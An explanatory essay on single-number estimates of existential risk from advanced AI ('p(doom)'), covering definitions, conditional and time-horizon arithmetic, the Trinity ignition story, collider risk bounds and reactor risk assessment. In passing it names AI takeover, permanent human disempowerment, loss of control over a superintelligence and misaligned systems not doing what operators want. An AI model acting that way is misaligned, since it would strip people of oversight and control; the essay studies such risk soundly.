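# Single-number estimates of existential risk from advanced AI: origins, methods and use in public debate

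## What does a single number for AI existential risk claim?

Researchers, company heads and commentators often summarize their view of advanced artificial intelligence in one percentage, the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins humanity's future. This figure is usually called p(doom), where p stands for probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation, and collects figures ranging from 0% to 99.9%. The figures differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they use the term for different events. It is hard to tell these two causes apart until speakers say which event they mean.

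### Terms

In this debate, "advanced AI" covers systems that match people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and systems that go far beyond them (superintelligence). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes a progression from rivalling human intelligence to far exceeding it. Neither term is precisely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the dates that AI researchers gave in 2023 for two milestones. The median was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", though the two phrases sound nearly synonymous to an outsider. Any estimate of risk "given AGI" therefore depends on a loosely defined term.

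The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential catastrophe as an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Later writers still use this definition. Besides extinction, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) describes three cases in which people or their descendants survive. Humanity might never reach technological maturity, might reach it in a dismal form that cannot be repaired, or might reach it in a good form that later developments ruin.

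The word "permanently" separates existential catastrophes from disasters that humanity could recover from. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms that affect about a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery, such as the Black Death. By that standard, a war that killed a billion people might not be an existential catastrophe, but a permanent loss of any human say over the future might be one, even in a peaceful and prosperous world. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and warn that evidence for one does not establish another. A process that could destroy global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill every survivor, because people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to differing degrees.

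Probability has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Physicists can check that figure by observing many atoms, but nobody can check a p(doom) this way because there is only one Earth to observe. A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes a claim. Bostrom asks for slightly more, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer should hold on present evidence. In that sense, a cave is unsafe if a visitor cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if the cave is empty.

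A single-number estimate of AI risk can change because the risk itself has changed or because people have learned more about it. A fall in p(doom), for example, could reflect better safeguards or just better information. The philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated a range of existential risks in *The Precipice*, makes this distinction for climate change. People acted to bring emissions below their earlier path, which lowered the risk. New evidence that temperatures respond less strongly to emissions than people had feared showed that the risk had been lower all along.

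Many of the figures are also conditional: they give the probability of one event supposing that another happens. The definition is a ratio,

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

so the probability that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. Multiplying the conditional figure by P(B) gives back the probability that both things happen.

### What an estimate has to specify

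A percentage has a definite meaning once the speaker has specified the outcome, time horizon, condition and cause. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King lists some readings in use: AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence does. A forecast for the next decade depends on whether language models can lead to AGI at all, whereas one that assumes superintelligence depends on how hard it is to give such a system acceptable aims.

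People easily confuse the outcomes because "doom" suggests death, which the technical definition does not require. A comment under King's essay imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both think humans will very likely lose power to AI, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Their figures differ because only Alice counts the loss of power as doom. Confusion can also make people seem to agree when they don't. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same figure, one of whom expects AI to strip humans for their atoms while the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live well. They would probably want different precautions. Loss of control is another distinct outcome. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary of that year's international assessment of AI, describes it as a hypothesised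 state in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control can be expensive. A loss of control that people can reverse would be an emergency rather than an existential catastrophe.

The time horizon matters because the probability of an event can only grow as the period lengthens. Sienicki and Sienicki call an extinction probability uninformative without its time span and assumptions. The period also matters for much smaller harms. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can look safe if we consider the chance of harm in a single interaction, but dangerous if we consider the chance of harm in any interaction during the year. If each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and there are a million independent conversations a year, the chance of at least one harm in a year is about 63%.

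People often give a number without stating the conditions it assumes. Some estimate the risk if someone builds superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does. They also differ on whether they assume governments and companies will carry on as they are. A forecast that allows for a vigorous response will be lower than a warning about what happens without one, and the same person may sincerely offer both.

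As for cause, the forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, looked at Ord's 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" within 100 years and found five things the phrase might cover:

- a system that is not even trying to do what its operators want
- a system that tries and makes a catastrophic mistake
- a system that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
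- a system that pursues what humanity believes it values and misses what it truly values
- a system with no aims of its own that destabilises something else, such as nuclear strategy

If Ord meant only some of these and thinks the others carry real risk, he would put the total risk from AI above 1 in 10.

### One set of beliefs, several figures

Mara, an invented forecaster, thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100. If that happens, she sees a 10% chance that AI nobody controls causes human extinction, a 15% chance that such AI leaves humans alive but permanently powerless, and a 5% chance that a group of people uses AI to set up a permanent dictatorship. She sees no existential risk from AI without superintelligence. She also worries about a disaster, perhaps an engineered pandemic, in which AI helps to kill at least a tenth of humanity and the rest recover.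 She puts the chance of this at 10% with superintelligence and 15% without it, because she expects superintelligence to improve medicine. To keep the sums simple, in this example these outcomes never overlap, only extinction and the recoverable disaster involve mass death, and 2100 is the cut-off for all of them.

| What Mara might mean by "doom" | Overall, by 2100 | If someone builds superintelligence |
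|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 6% | 10% |
| Humans permanently lose control to AI, whether or not they survive | 15% | 25% |
| Any existential catastrophe, including the dictatorship | 18% | 30% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 18% | 20% |

For the existential outcomes, the middle column is the right-hand column times 0.6. The mass-death figure needs one more term because that disaster can happen without superintelligence: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 15% = 18%. Mara's 30% is an average of two cases. She thinks governments are as likely as not to impose effective controls in time, and puts the risk at 10% if they do and 50% if they don't. So she could honestly report a p(doom) of 6%, 18%, 30% or 50% without changing her mind about anything. (Her 25% is closest to the "Compton constant", a 2025 MIT paper's name for the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence.)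 The two 18% figures match by coincidence. The events they measure overlap only in extinction, which accounts for 6%, so a colleague who meant mass death would seem to agree with Mara when she meant the other event.

One person's estimate of AI risk can vary with the outcome being estimated. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows the AI safety researcher's guesses of 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that period. The 46% includes 15 percentage points for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments, which don't have to involve a takeover or extinction.

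### Converting between time horizons

Converting an estimate from one time horizon to another requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. Suppose someone puts a 10% chance on catastrophe within ten years, and the risk is the same every year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for the decade is 0.90, the product of ten equal yearly chances. Each yearly chance is therefore 0.90^(1/10), or about 0.9895, and the yearly risk is about 1.05%. (Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low, because each year's risk applies only if the earlier years went safely.) Over 75 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 0.90^7.5, or about 0.45, so the risk is about 55%. Someone who says 10% over ten years and someone who says 55% over 75 years may hold the same view. Multiplying 10% by 7.5 would overstate the 75-year risk as 75%, and the same method would give 100% over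 a century.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the continuous form of this rule, in which the probability of extinction before time t is 1 − e^(−μt) and μ is a constant rate. It uses a constant rate because studies of how long species last suggest that one fits well. It also gives a version for a changing rate, which replaces μ with its average over the period.

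AI has no such fossil record, and there are decent reasons to expect an uneven rate. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models will not lead to AGI, but that AGI will be hard to align with human aims when it comes. They can hold a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Another comment there describes scenarios in which a single system gains a decisive advantage soon after AGI. Nearly all the danger would then fall within a few years, and applying the yearly rate from those years to a whole century would be badly wrong.

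The formula also fails when the rate is uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI poses no existential danger at all, and otherwise puts the risk at 20% per decade. Their ten-year figure is again 10%. Over 75 years it grows to about 41% instead of 55%, and it can never pass 50%, because they give even odds that AI will never cause the catastrophe.

### Bounds and ranges

An estimate is a best guess at a risk, while an upper bound is a level that the risk very probably does not exceed, and it can be far higher than the best guess. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, for example, calculate upper bounds on the risk of human extinction from natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species in any given year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true yearly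 risk is almost certainly lower. They think it is likely to be below 1 in 87,000, and it may be much smaller. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 1 in 14,000 as "the risk". They add that our species' long survival does not set a similar limit on risks our ancestors never faced, so the same argument cannot show that the risk from AI is low.

A bound is also only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Bostrom observes that when an analysis yields a tiny probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may easily be larger. For example, a calculation might put the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. If the calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk of disaster in that case is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in a hundred thousand. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility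 of error.

A single percentage also doesn't show how confident someone is in it. Ord wrote that each estimate in *The Precipice* "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", so 1 in 10 could be roughly 3% to 30%. MichaelA found even that range surprisingly precise for the subject. A commenter on the same post thought Ord meant that new information could well persuade him to change the number by a factor of three, but probably not by more.

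I think that is the useful way to read a range.

A spread of probabilities for a single yes-or-no event still implies a point estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should bet as if it were 10%. A listener can use the spread to judge how much there may be left to learn. Some theorists instead represent a belief as an interval with no privileged point inside it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the departures from standard probability theory.

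### Calibration

Forecasters usually earn trust through calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The result on a single day is weak evidence of calibration, because rain on a 30% day doesn't make the forecast wrong.

An existential catastrophe from AI can happen at most once, and if it causes extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If humanity is fine in 2100, a forecast of 10% will look better than one of 90%, with some justification, because it assigned the good outcome nine times the probability. But survival cannot show that 10% was right, because a forecast of 1% would fit that outcome slightly better, and one of 0.01% better still.

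The commenter on MichaelA's post suggests partially addressing this by testing the forecaster on other questions and hoping that their calibration carries over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that the field lacks resolved forecasts to test against, even for the nearer question of when AGI will arrive. One could at least score the same person on several different kinds of questions and see how much their calibration worsens from one kind to the next. That would give some idea of how much to discount their calibration on a question with no precedent.

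## Did anyone calculate the odds that the first atomic bomb would end the world?

The "Compton constant" takes its name from a story about Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. In the story, physicists calculated that the chance of the explosion igniting the atmosphere was just under three in a million, and went ahead. Physicists did study the danger, and a detailed report of their reasoning survives, but the figure is much harder to trace.

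### Teller's question

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the next big step towards a fusion weapon came in July 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley that included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. In Berkeley that year, Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release a lot of energy.

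Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, whose transcript the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought this very quickly convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer when he returned. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said that Teller's calculations had rested on unjustified assumptions and that he would not have bothered to make the trip.

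Compton remembered a more serious occasion, a private talk beside a lake in Michigan about whether the bomb might make the sea and the air explode. Nautilus dates this talk to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer travelled there from Los Alamos. Bethe's date of 1942 fits the Berkeley meeting better.

At Los Alamos, Teller asked Konopinski to study the problem more thoroughly. The surviving report, LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. It therefore cannot have reassured anyone beforehand, although Bethe said the answer was already "absolutely clear" by the time of the test. On the day of the test, Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension.

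### Why the air does not burn

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in a gas requires an extremely high temperature. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to its surroundings.

The heated region loses energy mainly through radiation. At these temperatures the electrons are separated from their nuclei, and the fast nuclei pass energy to them in collisions. When a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron gives off some of that energy as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes the region.

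Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared energy gains and losses across a range of temperatures, and where they were unsure of the physics they chose the assumption that made disaster look more likely. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they hit each other hard enough, that every fusion releases as much energy as one of the most productive reactions, and that all this energy stays where it is produced. The losses still exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, is very large at lower temperatures but falls to about 1.6 near 100 billion degrees.

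A bomb would also have to heat a great deal of air to that temperature. The particles that carry most of the fusion energy fly an average of 57 metres through air before they collide, so they would escape from a much smaller fireball. Heating a ball of that radius would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if no energy were wasted, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the escaping radiation would also strike more electrons and carry off some of their energy. This is a form of Compton scattering, the effect for which Compton had won his Nobel Prize. According to the report's summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

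The three physicists were less definite on the last page. They wrote that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and that a reaction which died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they thought that this gap and the complexity of their argument made further work highly desirable.

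The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 that resembles a risk estimate, and no results from which anyone could derive one. Its closest approach to a measure of safety is the ratio of 1.6 between two rates of energy flow. To turn that into a probability, someone would have to judge how likely the true ratio is to be below 1, and so how likely each assumption is to be wrong and by how much. The three physicists had set their assumptions at pessimistic extremes, which works well for showing that something won't happen but poorly for estimating how likely it is. They also didn't estimate the probability of kinds of burning they had not thought of.

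### Three in a million

The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about a conversation with Compton. In the passage that Inside Science reprints, Compton says he would not have gone ahead if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above roughly three in a million. Buck continues, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued." Buck thus reports both a limit on the risk Compton would accept and a calculated risk just below it, but she expressly attributes only the limit to him.

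Kent thinks it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the second number. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it, and Bethe replied through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe thought the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so the analysis left no scenario to assign a probability to. He suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

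Kent infers that Compton did say what Buck reported, because he seems never to have corrected her. Kent reasons that if she had misunderstood him, he could easily have denied it, and would surely have wanted to correct the record and defend himself against the charge of gambling with humanity's future. Compton's silence is reasonable but not very strong evidence. As Kent also notes, the article caused no controversy, so Compton had no public charge to answer, and he died three years later.

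There is also some evidence against Buck's account. Many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus raises the question of how much of the interview really took place. Bethe thought that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Two of the remarks she attributes to Compton are also hard to reconcile. In one he says it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than "to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", but in the other he is willing to run that chance at three in a million.

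Bethe offered a way to reconcile some of this when he told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so the matter "was still spooking in his mind" years afterwards. With the matter unresolved for him, Compton might well have had a rough sense of how much risk would have been tolerable. If he did give Buck the figure, it is decent evidence of the risk he was prepared to take to get the bomb during a world war, but almost no evidence of the chance that the atmosphere would ignite.

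Later retellings lost this distinction. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and treated "slightly less than three parts in a million" as the actual probability. Bethe replied in the same journal that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, also concluded that ignition was impossible in air or sea, even with bombs of unrealistically high yield.

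The number has also changed in retelling. In the note Horgan added to the Bethe interview, Compton approves the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the MIT paper that introduced the Compton constant, calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as under 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in a hundred thousand. That is ten times Buck's figure and ninety times the one in Horgan's note. Nobody could have caught these errors by checking the original calculation, because none exists.

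### Particle colliders

Kent looked into Compton's figure because some people had worried in 1999 that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the planet. The most discussed scenario involved "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of an exotic form of matter. If strangelets could be negatively charged, and if the collider made one that survived long enough to settle into ordinary material, it might draw in nuclei, convert them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

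Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think that this could not happen. Two groups also tried to bound the risk from observation. Cosmic rays have been producing violent collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate bounds under several sets of assumptions about how strangelets form. Arnon Dar and colleagues reasoned that strangelets made in space would eventually end up in stars and destroy them, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen.

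The table gives the bounds Kent reports for ten years of running, using the revised figures from Busza's group. The last column multiplies each bound by a world population of six billion.

| Source of the bound | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Busza's group, middle case | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
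| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero. The problem was how the physicists described them. In the first version of their paper, Busza's group gave bounds about ten times weaker than those in the table and described two of them, roughly 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They also wrote that the Dar result was a factor of 10⁸ below what safety required, but a risk 10⁸ times as high as 2 × 10⁻⁸ would make the destruction of the Earth close to certain.

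Dar's group concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, or 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million. If the risk were that high and the runs were independent, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

After Kent criticised these remarks, Busza's group withdrew theirs. Their revised paper does not try to decide what risk would be acceptable, and bases its case for safety on the theoretical arguments. Kent accepted this as a scientific correction. He was more troubled that, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the collider partly based on the original version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven had never sought a new authorisation.

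### How small is small enough?

A 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of death is negligible for one person. Kent compares it to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But if the event would kill everyone alive, multiplying the same probability by the world's population gives an average of 120 deaths. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the equivalent safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, called this multiplication "absurd".

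Kent defends it with two standard principles of risk analysis. Killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and a gamble is at least as bad as a sure loss equal to its average. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. He thinks no government would have approved a physics experiment that was sure to kill 120 members of the public, so a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is not enough reassurance on its own. By the same arithmetic, Compton's limit of three in a million comes to about 6,900 expected deaths, given the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

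Kent derives a stricter limit from British rules for radioactive waste disposal, under which a risk above one in a million per year of killing around five people would be unacceptable. That is an average of 0.000005 deaths a year. Applying the same average to an event that would kill everyone on Earth gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count equally and the population stays about the same for another billion years, the loss is some ten million times greater and the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. He admits this last step is controversial, partly because it isn't clear who bears the loss when people never come to exist.

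One objection is that the argument counts harms and ignores benefits. He thinks this is partly fair, since science has value and a discovery might one day save many lives. But anyone who defends the experiment this way has to argue that it is worth the risk, and can no longer call the risk negligible. Another objection is that limits this low would stop much of human activity. He answers that nobody has yet identified the activities that would have to stop, and that more research before switching on RHIC could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on its risk.

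Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a different defence, the "asteroid test", by which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids (about one in a billion per year). Many thoughtful people find this persuasive, but Kent argues that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could hardly excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

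The core of this argument seems right, at least for an experiment with modest benefits. It is much less clear how it applies to a wartime bomb project, where the alternative might have been a German bomb. Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ is also hard to apply in practice, because an argument that a risk is that small would have to be extremely reliable.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A tiny calculated risk, as Bostrom observed, can easily be smaller than the chance of a flaw in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

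P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the risk if the argument holds, whereas the public is exposed to P(X).

Bethe's "simply impossible" amounts to setting P(X|A) at zero, but P(X) can still be above zero because the argument might be flawed. If there had been a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the physicists' reasoning about the atmosphere, and a 3 in 1,000 chance that the air would ignite given such a flaw, the overall risk would have been three in a million. (These inputs are invented to reach that figure, and nothing suggests that Compton reasoned this way.) Such a number would be a subjective probability, and it would mostly measure confidence in the physicists. Teller reasoned somewhat similarly when he wrote to Fermi in October 1945. He saw "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the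 air, but said the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

The collider gives an example with a published figure. The Dar bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, and Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument for it. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Suppose further that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if the argument fails. The formula gives

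(2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.997) + (0.0001 × 0.003) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷.

That is about 150 times the stated figure, and recalculating the first term more precisely would make almost no difference.

To gauge how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical journals, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny of the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. Nuclear weapons designers made errors too. In 1954 those at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The test went badly wrong despite well-understood theory and high stakes, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

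The collider arguments also failed, but no disaster followed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark, later a co-author of the MIT paper, and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. After correcting for this effect, they still estimated the risk at below 10⁻¹² per year.

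Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a longer series of repairs to the safety argument for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that this one might. A 2003 CERN report therefore relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate at once. A pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004, and in 2008 CERN turned to a new argument based partly on observations of white dwarf stars. The conclusion that the collider was safe never changed. Johnson takes this as a possible sign that the researchers were working towards a desired result, but the same pattern would be expected if the collider was safe all along and the early arguments were careless.

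The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. An error in a proof that something is safe seldom means that it is dangerous, and LA-602 made such pessimistic assumptions that many possible errors would not have changed its conclusion. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to use, but they say a very low one needs an argument of its own. If the original argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below one in a trillion to meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

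Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. Without any plausible mechanism, the world is just as likely to end because someone did not drop the pencil, so the two risks cancel. Where a mechanism does exist, independent arguments for safety help. The 2008 black hole analysis contains three, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. The first is that the black holes would evaporate. The second is that any which did not would be unable to shed their electric charge. The third is that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

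This correction matters much less when the stated risk is already large. Suppose the stated risk is 10% and the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The total risk would be about 10.1% if disaster were certain when the argument failed, and 9.99% if disaster were impossible in that case. Almost any mistake in an estimate of one in a billion means that the true figure should be higher, but a mistake in an estimate of 10% could easily mean that it should be lower.

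A p(doom) of 10% changes little in this example because the argument behind it is 99.9% likely to be sound. Few arguments about AI deserve that much confidence, so the example doesn't show that the estimate is robust. If the chance of a serious flaw is one half, the same formula gives anything from 5% to 55%, depending on how likely doom is if the argument fails.

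## What happened when reactor risk was summed up in one number, and can the method be used for AI?

Reactor engineers know that a nuclear reactor's core can melt and want to know how often to expect it, whereas the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition wanted to know whether a runaway reaction could happen at all. There have been too few meltdowns to calculate a reliable rate from them alone. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers break the rare accident into more common failures, measure how often those happen, and calculate the accident rate from them. The first full-scale study of this kind appeared in the United States in 1975. Just over three years later its publisher, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, declared the study's overall risk figure unreliable but kept the method. Several groups are now adapting that method to AI.

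### How the calculation works

An analyst begins with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and goes through the safety systems in order, asking whether each one works. Each question splits the path in two. The resulting diagram is called an event tree, and every path through it is an accident sequence. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities along its path, each conditional on the steps before it.

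To find the probability that one safety system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to its causes. Gates in the tree show how the causes combine. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probabilities of rare causes roughly add. At an AND gate, all the causes have to occur, so the probabilities of independent causes multiply. The tree ends in events common enough to count, such as a valve sticking or an operator missing an alarm. Finally, the analyst multiplies the frequency of each initiating event by the probability of each sequence that ends in core damage, and adds up the results.

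Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years on average, and has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. A pump fails to deliver water if its motor doesn't start (6 times in 1,000) or its valve sticks (4 times in 1,000), which makes about 1 in 100. If the two pumps fail independently, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. The core can also melt if the control rods fail to shut the reactor down, which in this example happens 1 time in 100,000. The total is

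0.1 × (0.0001 + 0.00001) = 0.000011 per year,

or about one meltdown in 91,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, perhaps a flood in the pump room or a mistake that one maintenance crew made twice. This is a common-cause failure. The probability of losing both pumps becomes

(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059,

and the total rises to about one meltdown in 17,000 years. The pumps are exactly as reliable as before, but the risk is more than five times as high. The shared cause also limits how much extra equipment can help. The table shows the chance that every backup pump fails, assuming that a shared cause would disable a third pump too.

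| Backup pumps | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The third pump would cut the cooling system's chance of failure by only about 15%, but an analyst who ignored the shared cause would think it made the system a hundred times safer.

Engineers have disagreed by far more than this about real reactors. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute that began in 1969 over how often a reactor would fail to shut down when something routine went wrong. General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion. Regulatory staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts, some 400 billion times more often, and their adviser Stephen Hanauer accused the company of using "fake probabilities". One consultant's estimate, also about 1 in 1,000, allowed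 for single causes that could disable several components at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric presumably reached its figure by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures as though they were independent.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a political reason to want a number for reactor risk. A 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study had estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, and opponents of nuclear power constantly quoted that figure. The commission answered that such an accident was extremely improbable, but its only evidence was a poll of experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year.

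Wellock recounts that attempts in the 1960s to produce better estimates failed. One contractor could show only that major accidents were no more frequent than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million years of operation to one in ten million billion. Regulatory staff thought both were useless, and the commission did not publish them. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed for missiles. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision.

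The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years and about 70 person-years of work. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the commission expected by about 1980. It estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. The chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people was 1 in 1 million per year across all 100 reactors, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many in an American town or city. Someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in an accident there, compared with about 1 in 4,000 for a car accident and 1 in 2 million for lightning.

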